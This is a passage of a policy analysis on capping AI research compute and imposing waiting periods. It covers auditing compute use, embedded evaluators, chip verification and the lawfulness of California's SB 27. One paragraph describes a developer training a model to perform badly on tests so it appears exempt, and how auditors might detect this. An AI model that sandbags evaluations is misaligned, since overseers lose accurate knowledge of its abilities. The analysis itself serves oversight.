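Amodei would let governments act on risk directly. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he proposed that a government be able to block both commercial releases and internal training or deployment if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. A model that reached certain levels of capability could go ahead only if safety and security had improved accordingly. Hubinger's preference for blocking internal deployment also fits this approach, as does one of annawang's options, in which a wait lasts until the developer meets some condition instead of ending on a fixed day.

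This approach would let officials hold back a dangerous model and let a safe one through, while a fixed wait delays both. In August the AI Futures Project itself called a limit on risk its best guess at the ideal system, if governments could do it well. It suggested, for example, that each company might have to keep existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) below 1% a month. Companies would then have a reason to use safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient.

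But a 1% risk each month adds up to about 11% a year, and assessors would have to tell 1% from, say, 3% for a kind of disaster that has never happened. By the end of November, Westover was arguing that current methods could not support such decisions. Under the usual method, auditors review a company's safety case, and the company halts development if they find it unconvincing. According to Westover, nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under strong pressure to continue, auditors would probably approve such models anyway, and companies would carry on with official approval.

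Westover also worried that safety cases might stop development for too long. Both worries arise if nobody can show that a capable model is safe. A strict auditor would then approve nothing and a lenient one would approve nearly everything, so the result would depend more on the auditor than on the model. Companies might also receive different treatment for reasons unrelated to safety. Even METR and Anthropic did not fully agree on whether Anthropic's July models had passed the company's early warning threshold.

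Better assessments would not solve everything. Westover imagined a magic box that could determine whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company that relied on it would still be developing methods that a foreign government might steal. It would also be like a driver who plans to brake only at the edge of a cliff. Rivals would have little reason to believe its promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now would show that it was serious. And because evidence of bad behaviour could stop a model's deployment, companies might avoid tests that could reveal it.

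These are good reasons not to rely on risk assessments alone, but weaker reasons to leave them out, because a fixed limit also reflects a judgment about risk, made once and in advance. A model could be dangerous even if its developer complied with every compute share and waiting period. Lifland prefers compute caps to Amodei's approach and expects decisions to be contested, but still thinks governments should be able to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. Amodei wants a waiting period as well as the power to block. They disagree mainly about whether to cap compute now and whether to rely mostly on risk assessments.

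### Political support

The choice of limit also affects who will support slowing down. Leicht distinguishes limits on resources such as compute from safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and from limits on how much progress they may make at a time. A person can want strict safety standards without wanting slower progress, or oppose nearly all safety regulation but want AI to advance slowly enough for defenders and institutions to adapt.

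Limits on compute appeal even to some people who want AI to spread faster, because these limits leave more chips for products. Leicht cites Mark Zuckerberg, who suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, and David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI and doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself. Leicht thinks such limits are popular because they look easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they are also fairly easy to game.

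He would eventually use all three kinds in sequence, and wants people to work out the details before a crisis, because otherwise politicians may shut down a company or ban new models. On this view, moderate pacing could protect the industry from a harsher crackdown, so even opponents of safety regulation have a reason to support it.

Developers may support one limit more than the other. Amodei endorsed a waiting period, which would leave Anthropic free to use all its research chips, and Lifland thinks he is less keen on a compute cap. If Lifland and Dean are right that the two limits are about equally good, this difference in support could matter more than any difference in effect.

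## Could anyone check that developers comply?

To enforce any of these limits, someone would have to find out what a developer's chips are doing. Lifland divides the job into two parts. Auditors must confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using others they can't see. Most proposals so far deal with the visible chips.

### One audit from start to finish

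Dean and Larsen describe how such an audit might work. Suppose a developer has chips equivalent to 300,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison. They supply about 100 million chip-hours if they run around the clock for two weeks.

The company's software first logs every job in a database. Each entry records the chip-hours, chip type, time and user. For a research job, it also records the code, the datasets, any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it started. When a model answers a request, the entry records which model it was, the amount of text, whether the company later trained on that text and, usually, a transcript.

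The company then converts all the hours into H100 hours, and both AI classifiers and people sort them into capabilities research and other uses. The company counts idle chips separately, including spares and new machines not yet running.

Every two weeks or so, the company publishes a disclosure, and an outside auditor verifies all of it. The disclosure gives the shares, the company's method, its conversion rates, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

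Suppose the auditor finds that 5 million hours claimed as safety research went into making models more capable. The figures in this table are invented.

| Use | Company's figures (million chip-hours) | Auditor's figures (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 15 | 20 |
| Serving customers | 55 | 55 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 11 | 11 |
| Safety and other research | 12 | 7 |
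| Idle | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The company claimed to use 15% of its compute for capabilities research, the most the law allowed, but it actually used 20%, a third more. In the illustrative formula used earlier, cutting research from 64% of compute to 15% makes progress about three times slower, while cutting it to 20% makes progress about 2.4 times slower. An intelligence explosion that would have taken six months without the cap would therefore take about 14 months instead of 18, so mislabelling 5% of compute would remove about 30% of the delay.

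The same error matters more under a stricter limit. If a developer with no cap spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, an extra 5% of its total compute increases that research by only 8%. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested minimum shares that would leave 5% of compute for capabilities research, so an extra 5% would double that research. The group allowed for this in its forecasts by assuming that safety research would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute would.

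Random sampling would probably select disguised projects, but recognising what they are for would be harder. These projects account for 5 million of the 12 million hours of safety and other research, so a sample of 30 projects from that category would include about 12 of them.

### How the figures could be wrong

A project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, so a company can honestly describe it either way. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way, even if they disagreed about how much a project helps capabilities. If auditors still found the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

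The AI Futures Project's rule that companies publish their safety research would make such a definition unnecessary. But a company might then keep its production code out of its safety experiments to prevent leaks, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if the company used all of it for capabilities, and raise it to 25% if the system worked.

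A company could also use chips that never appear in its database for research, by renting them through another firm or paying a contractor to run experiments. In the example, 5% of compute equals 15,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 20 megawatts. It would be hard for a company to hide that many chips in its own building, but much easier if they were in a large cloud provider's data centers, among chips used by other customers.

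Dean and Larsen worry most about companies using outside compute and mislabelling research, partly because both can happen without anyone deciding to lie. A manager who runs short of research chips may send more work to contractors. Dean and Larsen want each company to state in its disclosure that it is doing neither.

Customer traffic creates another gap, because serving customers is a permitted use but produces text that the developer can train on. A friendly customer could use the model to generate and grade training data, then sell the data back to the developer. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data. Auditors would find this hard to check for customers whose contracts forbid the developer to keep transcripts, because the log would record how much text the model processed but not its content.

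The conversion rate between chips also affects the result. Suppose a developer uses 50 million hours on H100s and 20 million on a newer chip, and all its capabilities research runs on the newer chip, using 6 million of those hours. If the developer counts each new chip as 2.5 H100s, research uses 15 million of 100 million H100-hours, or 15%. If the new chip actually does the work of four H100s, research uses 24 million of 130 million, or more than 18%, and the developer has broken the cap even though it labelled every job correctly.

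This is why Dean and Larsen want the conversion rates published. Casper, Bailey and Schreier had already warned in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that unclear accounting rules could create loopholes in laws that rely on compute. They also wanted rules that would not discourage companies from reducing risks. A cap might discourage this if it counted safety testing as capabilities research.

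#### Could auditors keep the error to 6%?

Dean and Larsen accept that their basic audit is too weak to verify a real slowdown, because a costly cap would give companies strong reasons to evade it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is their own estimate for a system that is still a proposal.

The importance of the 6% error depends on whether it is a percentage of all compute or of the research figure. If the auditor could miss 6% of all compute, a company reporting a 15% research share might be using 21%. To be sure that the true share stayed within 15%, a government would have to set the legal cap at 9%. If the error were 6% of the research figure, the true share would be at most about 16%, which would hardly matter.

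Penalties could reduce the error by making people more careful. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later into financial reports or another channel with real liability. Executives could still lie, and staff could deceive the executives, but a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a good reason to check them. The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how companies divide their compute, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access.

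Companies could start keeping these records before any law requires them. A legislature could then write its rules around a system that people had already tested.

### Checking a waiting period

To check that a company is complying with a waiting period, an auditor needs to know when the period began, which models the company is running and what it is using them for.

The starting date is harder to verify under some rules than others. SB 27 counts from the last change to a model's weights, so a company could shorten its wait by claiming an earlier finish, and the auditor would have to check that claim against the training logs. annawang's rule avoids this problem because the wait starts only when the auditor receives the fingerprint of the model's weights, so a company that files late only waits longer. Patel's wait starts with the public release, which everyone can see, though an auditor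 would still have to confirm that the public and internal models were the same or closely related.

An auditor can also compute the fingerprint of a model running on the company's machines and look it up in the list of filed models. If the model is not listed, or its wait has not ended, the company may use it only as the law permits during the wait. According to the report on the *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research group FAR.AI, it is technically feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. Such proof would also let customers know whether they were using the version that outside experts had tested.

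Some rules apply only to models that are much more capable than earlier ones. A company might train a new model to perform badly on tests so that it appears exempt. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by using AI systems to search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to perform badly.

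Dean and Larsen's log would help auditors see what the company was using a model for, because it links each internal request to any research jobs that followed. An auditor could search for every job that a model launched while the model was still waiting. It would be harder to catch a researcher who asked the new model for advice and then typed in the resulting experiment by hand. The auditor might have to read the conversation and decide whether it was about safety or capabilities.

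The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these judgments with practice. If they can't, a government could allow safety research with the new model only within the share of compute whose results the company publishes.

Internal logs could also miss research that customers do with the newest model and pass back to the company. Lifland adds that the company could use another developer's newest model. So the auditor would have to look at external traffic as well, and account for all the company's chips.

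A waiting period probably needs a more accurate audit than a cap does, because even a small breach can undermine the wait. In the example, a 6% error in the audit would let a developer use the equivalent of 18,000 H100s to run a model still in its waiting period.

### Evaluators inside the company

Someone reading the logs from outside may not know what a project is for, but evaluators who work inside the company can ask the people doing it. Amodei called these embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would have access similar to an employee's, check that the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents.

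Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company runs its models, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo, a testing organisation, has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator and so stands to benefit from the idea, but its argument about timing is sound.

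Anthropic has gone furthest in trying embedded evaluation. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

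In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. METR used this kind of access to assess Anthropic's progress, putting the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff saw internal figures on training compute, so a company can evidently show outsiders much of what a compute audit would need.

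Dean and Larsen's audit would publish the division of compute every two weeks, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. The audit would also need far more people than METR used, since the work would never end and would cover every large developer.

#### Are they independent enough?

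Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment. But Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic could take away.

Much of the evidence that METR is too close to AI companies comes from its own disclosures. It has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

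METR has still disagreed publicly with Anthropic over whether the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evaluators' lack of authority seems the more serious problem. An evaluator who finds that a company has broken its own cap can report it unless the company redacts the finding, but cannot make the company comply.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors work for public agencies, and a bank can't send them home or delete their findings. Most of their reports are confidential, so the public learns less from them than from METR, but the supervisors can order a bank to change its practices.

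Even legal powers are not always enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An AI law would therefore have to give evaluators secure access and some power to act, and the evaluators would have to be willing to use that power against a company they saw every day.

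Amodei's November proposals for legislation included embedded evaluators, whose access could be harder to withdraw if the law required it. The evaluators would also need oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) called for credible oversight of auditors and a rapid increase in their numbers. It also proposed a scale of assurance levels to show readers how much a given audit can establish. It recommended the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

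### Finding and watching the chips

Evaluators inside a company may never learn about chips that it uses somewhere else. A government would need checks on the hardware itself to find them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors could verify now or in the near future. Compute is easier to verify because it is measurable and only a few companies have a lot of it.

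Some of the necessary records already exist. Chipmakers know which companies buy their chips, and cloud providers know how much each customer rents. A registry would combine such records and track each chip as it changed hands. An auditor could then compare a developer's database with the registry and ask about any missing chips.

Some controls on exported technology also exist. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal helped design and set up a controlled computing environment for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. In *Verifying The Stack* (2026), the firm recommends making independent oversight a standard part of such arrangements, which are meant to keep adversaries from exploiting American AI. It tells readers to bear its own interest in mind. Verifying a cap on research would require different measurements, but could use some of the same equipment and inspectors.

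Location checks could help keep a registry accurate. A server at a known place sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy, so a government would need many servers to locate chips precisely.

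Chips themselves could also provide evidence of compliance. Some recent AI chips can already produce a signed statement of the firmware they are running, which cloud customers use to check that their data are safe. Proposals for on-chip controls go much further, such as chips that keep a tamper-proof count of their operations or that won't work in a large cluster without a licence.

New chips take years to design and replace the old ones gradually, so a rule that starts in 2027 could not depend on new chip features. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests fitting monitoring devices to the networks of existing data centres instead. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which leaves a pattern in the network traffic. The system is meant for rival countries that do not trust each other's chips. Cankaya,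 who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the paper as a working draft and asks engineers and policy experts for corrections.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. If one layer failed, the others might still catch a violation. But engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these tools. IFP wants the US government to fund research on verification and build one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute in other countries without those countries' cooperation.

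Hardware checks would be best at finding hidden chips and large training runs. They would be much less useful for deciding whether an experiment was safety or capabilities research, since the chips may perform almost the same calculations in both cases. Someone would still have to read the code and talk to the researchers to decide that.

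## Would such limits be lawful in the United States?

Only a law can force a company to stop after an auditor reports a breach. As of December 2026, no federal law clearly lets the government cap the compute a company uses for research or make it wait before using its own model. Congress could almost certainly pass one. California is trying to act before Congress does, though Congress could override it. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might violate antitrust law.

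No American court has ruled on either kind of limit, so predictions of how judges would treat one must rely on older cases.

### Powers the president already has

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It also lets the government demand information from industry. The 2023 executive order on reporting large training runs relied on this last power, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude to the military without the company's restrictions on its use, which is a very different purpose from imposing a speed limit.

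A president could use the Act's power to "allocate" materials to reserve part of a developer's chips for defence work, which would leave fewer for research. But Congress wrote the Act to get more of what the country needs in a crisis, and an order meant to make companies do less research would reverse that purpose. Congress also restricted the use of the allocation power to control how a material is distributed in the general market. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilians.

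Export control law has been used to restrict AI models, including the two that Anthropic suspended in 2026. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule under the act to control exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but withdrew it in May.

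Export control law has less reach inside the United States. It treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export, so a strict rule could keep a developer's foreign researchers away from a new model's weights. That would hurt a company with many foreign staff, but it wouldn't obviously stop American staff from using the model. Companies would find such a rule hard to challenge, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review.

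The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has the broadest wording. After declaring an emergency, a president may block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Since January 2025, Treasury rules based on the Act have barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But the Act requires the emergency to come largely from abroad, and most of the feedback loop in AI research takes place in American companies.

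#### Why courts might say no

If a president used one of these laws to impose a general cap anyway, the companies would probably challenge it under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides something of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given the Environmental Protection Agency the power to set emission limits on the assumption that power companies would shift production from coal to gas and renewables. A rule that made AI companies shift chips from research to serving customers would look similar.

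*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) took away another defence. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but judges now decide for themselves what the law means.

The Court was similarly sceptical of emergency powers when it later decided *Learning Resources v. Trump*. In February 2026 it held by six votes to three that the 1977 Act doesn't authorise tariffs, even though the Act lets a president "regulate" imports. Three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the words was enough to decide the case.

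This ruling does not settle whether a research cap would be lawful. Unlike a tariff, a cap is not a tax, and the Act does mention prohibiting transactions. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented, has also argued that the doctrine should not apply to national security. Still, the majority did not read "regulate" to include tariffs, so it seems unlikely to read an Act about foreign threats as allowing limits on domestic research.

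A president who acted without a statute would be in a weaker legal position. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

A government can achieve much through informal pressure if nobody sues. OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 at the government's insistence, and a company that wants federal contracts and export licences may prefer to comply. Such pressure can hold back one release, but it is a poor basis for a rule that every rival has to trust, because officials can change their demands at any time.

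### What Congress could do

A short statute would remove most of these doubts. Congress may regulate trade between the states, and the Supreme Court reads this power broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court held that the power covers marijuana grown at home for personal use, because of the effect on the national market. It applies much more clearly to companies that spend billions of dollars on chips and sell to customers in every state.

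Congress wouldn't have to choose every number itself. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a system in which Congress set goals and standards for subsidising phone and internet service, and an agency worked out how much to collect. A statute could therefore set an initial cap and waiting period, and let an agency change them after considering factors listed in the statute. To guard against a challenge under the major questions doctrine, the statute should explicitly mention research compute and internal deployment.

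Some of the affected companies are asking for a law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei complained in June that policy, "and especially legislation", moves very slowly. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who wrote in December that governments would need to define the safe frontier for AI development in law during 2027. Microsoft's recommendations include graduated safeguards on AI systems that do AI research.

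The federal proposals are still at an early stage. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would create a national framework, but nobody had formally introduced it by early December, and the new Congress doesn't begin until 3 January. The White House (2026) also proposed a national policy framework, which has not become law. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, writes that Congress seems unable to compromise on AI and that states are filling the gap.

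### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors it with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

| Subject | SB 27 as introduced |
|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP |
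| Research compute cap | A maximum percentage of compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents; percentage blank |
| Waiting period | Counts from the last change to a model's weights and applies to models above 10^25 FLOP; length blank |
| Start of both limits | 1 April 2027 |
| Regulator | California's Office of Emergency Services, which from July 2027 could also limit the rate of progress in other ways and set a minimum share of compute for safety |
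| Reports | Capabilities, division of compute and staff surveys; independent verification compulsory from 1 October 2028 |
| Penalties | Court orders, and fines per violation per day of up to $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater; percentage blank |

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that the emergency office would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every three months. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving developers, without naming them. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before tightening the rules. These steps would slow the regulator but help the state defend its decisions in court.

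To take effect on 1 April 2027, SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires two thirds of each house. Under California's constitution, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028 at the earliest. The session begins in earnest only on 4 January, so legislators would have less than three months to pass the bill.

SB 27 is part of a larger package. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that lawmakers also want a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, the subject of SB 11. AB 1 would put state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers and let the emergency office suspend a model's training, use or release. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorsed AB 1 and expected it to pass in similar form. He also endorsed SB 27, but wrote that he would not have a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement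 it badly or too aggressively.

#### The exemption for smaller models

The AI Futures Project wants SB 27 to pass and has advised the Secure AI Project on it, but it also has criticisms of the bill. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could, "quite optimistically", provide a year or so of extra time. They worry most that developers would avoid its limits by doing their research with models below 10^25 FLOP.

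How much this matters depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP matches a six-month-old model trained with about 2.4 × 10^25. If software progress has since doubled in speed, it matches one trained with about 6 × 10^25. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the small new model could well be as good as the large old ones that have completed a six-month wait, though it probably couldn't match a 10^26 FLOP model so soon. Developers don't publish exact training compute, so outsiders can't tell how wide the gap already is, but it will widen every month.

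The exemption could also free whole companies from both limits. Lifland and colleagues read the bill as counting only research on models above the threshold toward the $1 billion, so a developer that moved enough of its work to smaller models would no longer be a "very large frontier developer".

Removing the exemption looks like the right fix. Exemptions of this kind usually protect small companies, but the spending test already does that. The exemption therefore mostly spares companies that spend over a billion dollars a year on research the inconvenience of waiting to use small models.

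#### Timing, checks and fines

Lifland and colleagues also fear that the bill's limits would be too weak and start too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a median forecast of May 2027, one month after the limits would start, for an AI system that outperforms the best human AI researchers. His colleagues' medians are later in 2027. Even if these forecasts are a year or two too early, a weak first cap would use up much of the time the bill is meant to gain.

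For the first 18 months, the state would have to take the companies' figures largely on trust. The cap starts in April 2027, but independent verification isn't compulsory until October 2028, and the regulator has no power to audit the companies itself before then. A legislature could fix this by making verification compulsory from April 2027, if enough qualified auditors existed.

The clause on fines also leaves the amount blank, so they could be trivial or ruinous. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would take about half a per cent of that, which might be worth paying for faster research. A daily fine of one per cent of annual revenue would be about $670 million, more than three times the company's daily revenue. Only the attorney general could enforce the clause, and there are no criminal penalties.

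California can punish past harm without SB 27. In November Bonta's office sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A suit like this may make companies more careful, but it can't set a pace for the industry.

### Could federal law or other states' interests defeat it?

Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. The current draft of the Great American AI Act would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years after enactment. A cap on research compute is clearly such a law. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, it would almost certainly override both of SB 27's limits, and the override would last longer than most of the periods the limits are meant to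 cover.

No existing federal law clearly preempts SB 27. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the department would have to persuade a judge to block SB 27.

It might argue that California was interfering with foreign policy, since the federal government treats AI as a contest with China. A similar argument succeeded in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), where the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it conflicted with agreements the president had made with European governments. SB 27 conflicts with no comparable agreement, only with a general wish to stay ahead of China, so the argument would depend on a much broader reading of the case.

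#### Pigs and data centres

Under the dormant commerce clause, courts may strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses from other states or burdens trade between states too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. SB 27 doesn't favour Californian companies. If anything, it falls hardest on them, because many of the largest developers have their headquarters in California.

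The companies would more likely object that California was regulating data centres in Texas and Tennessee. *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) weakened that objection. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, though nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. Farmers argued that a state may not in effect control what happens in other states. All nine justices refused to treat such effects as nearly always unlawful, and the Court dismissed the farmers' case by five votes to four.

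A court could treat a compute cap differently from the pork rule because the cap would reach further. Farmers could keep using small pens for pork sold in other states, but SB 27 would make a developer change its research wherever it took place, even if the resulting model never reached a Californian customer. The justices in *Ross* also disagreed about the older test that compares a law's local benefits with its burden on interstate trade, and most of them left it available. A judge applying it would have to weigh the value of preventing a disaster that has not happened against billions of dollars in lost research.

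SB 27 would probably survive a challenge from companies whose researchers work in California, since a state may regulate what people do within its borders. A company that did all its research elsewhere would have a better case. California is important partly because its choices have effects elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that the way the state carries out its existing AI law, SB 53, has consequences across the country and abroad.

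### Are the limits restrictions on speech?

The First Amendment protects computer code to some extent. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption software abroad, including on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program and challenged the requirement. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the licensing system violated his right to free speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the judges never issued a final ruling. The *Bernstein* opinion is still often cited, although it is not binding precedent.

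In *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 ruling that still stands, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also accepted that code performs functions, and that the government may regulate those functions if it has an important reason and restricts no more speech than necessary.

A research compute cap would probably pass that test. It would limit computing operations regardless of the resulting model's output, and a company could still publish any idea it had. The Supreme Court accepted a much more direct burden on speech in January 2025, when it unanimously upheld, on national security grounds, the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The government would have to show a real danger, as it did in that case, and a judge might want more evidence than forecasts.

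The waiting period is more open to legal challenge because SB 27 would let a researcher ask a new model how to make training safer during the wait, but not how to make it more effective. A company could argue that the state was restricting a conversation because of its topic, which courts treat with great suspicion. California would reply that it was regulating the use of a tool in a dangerous industrial process. California's argument seems the better one when AI agents run thousands of experiments, but weaker when a person asks a question and reads the answer. Exempting human conversations without a cap would leave a large loophole, though.

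Delaying public release invites the strongest objection, particularly if the developer wants to publish its model's weights for anyone to download. Courts dislike any rule that stops people from publishing something before a judge has found it unlawful. It is an open question whether a file of weights counts as speech, since hardly anyone can read billions of numbers and learn from them as people do from source code.

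#### Compulsory reports

The reports that SB 27 requires could run into legal trouble sooner than the limits. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court that covers California considered a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. It held that the law was probably unconstitutional because it forced the companies to speak about controversial matters.

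The number of hours a chip spends on research is a much less contentious subject, and governments have long required companies to disclose plain facts about their business. A requirement to disclose estimates of how dangerous a model is would be easier to challenge in court, and so perhaps would a requirement to disclose surveys of how much AI helps staff. A cautious government could have companies send such material to the regulator in confidence and publish only their compute figures.

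### Is an idle chip property that the state has taken?

The Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. If a cap left a developer with chips it couldn't use, the developer might ask the government to pay for them. Anthropic alone has promised cloud providers hundreds of billions of dollars, so the compensation could be very large.

The developer would probably lose a claim that the limit took its property without compensation. When a rule restricts how owners may use their property but doesn't seize it, courts usually apply a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much money the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of rule it is. A research cap forbids one use of a chip, but the developer could still earn money by using the chip to serve customers.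 The Supreme Court has also warned that owners of movable goods used in business should expect new regulation to reduce the goods' value, possibly to nothing.

A temporary limit is even less likely to count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), planners had stopped nearly all building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they worked out how to protect the lake. The Court held that this moratorium was not automatically a taking. A wait of 60 or 90 days would be much shorter.

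Investors' expectations could help either side. A company that bought its chips before anyone proposed a cap might argue that it had no warning. A company would struggle to argue this if it bought them after July 2026, when its own chief executive had signed a letter about pacing AI development. Even if a company won its claim, it would normally receive compensation and the limit would stay in force.

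Rules that make companies publish their research, such as the one the AI Futures Project suggested for safety work, raise a more serious problem. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising confidentiality. A state could reduce this risk by announcing the rule before the research began, so that no company could claim it had expected secrecy.

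### Could the companies simply agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce commit one of the clearest violations. Courts usually find such an agreement illegal without considering whether it did any good. They can fine a company $100 million or more and send executives to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

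A developer may lawfully slow down alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, or because it notices that a rival has slowed down. The legal risk begins when developers each promise to wait because the others have promised. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites a leading developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if others at the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Publicly expressing that hope carries little legal risk, but if three rivals replied that they accepted, a prosecutor could call the exchange an agreement.

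The nearest precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The companies settled and accepted an order barring such agreements. They weren't acting to protect public safety, and a settlement doesn't bind later courts, but the case shows that an agreement to develop technology more slowly can count as a restraint of trade.

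#### Why safety is a weak defence

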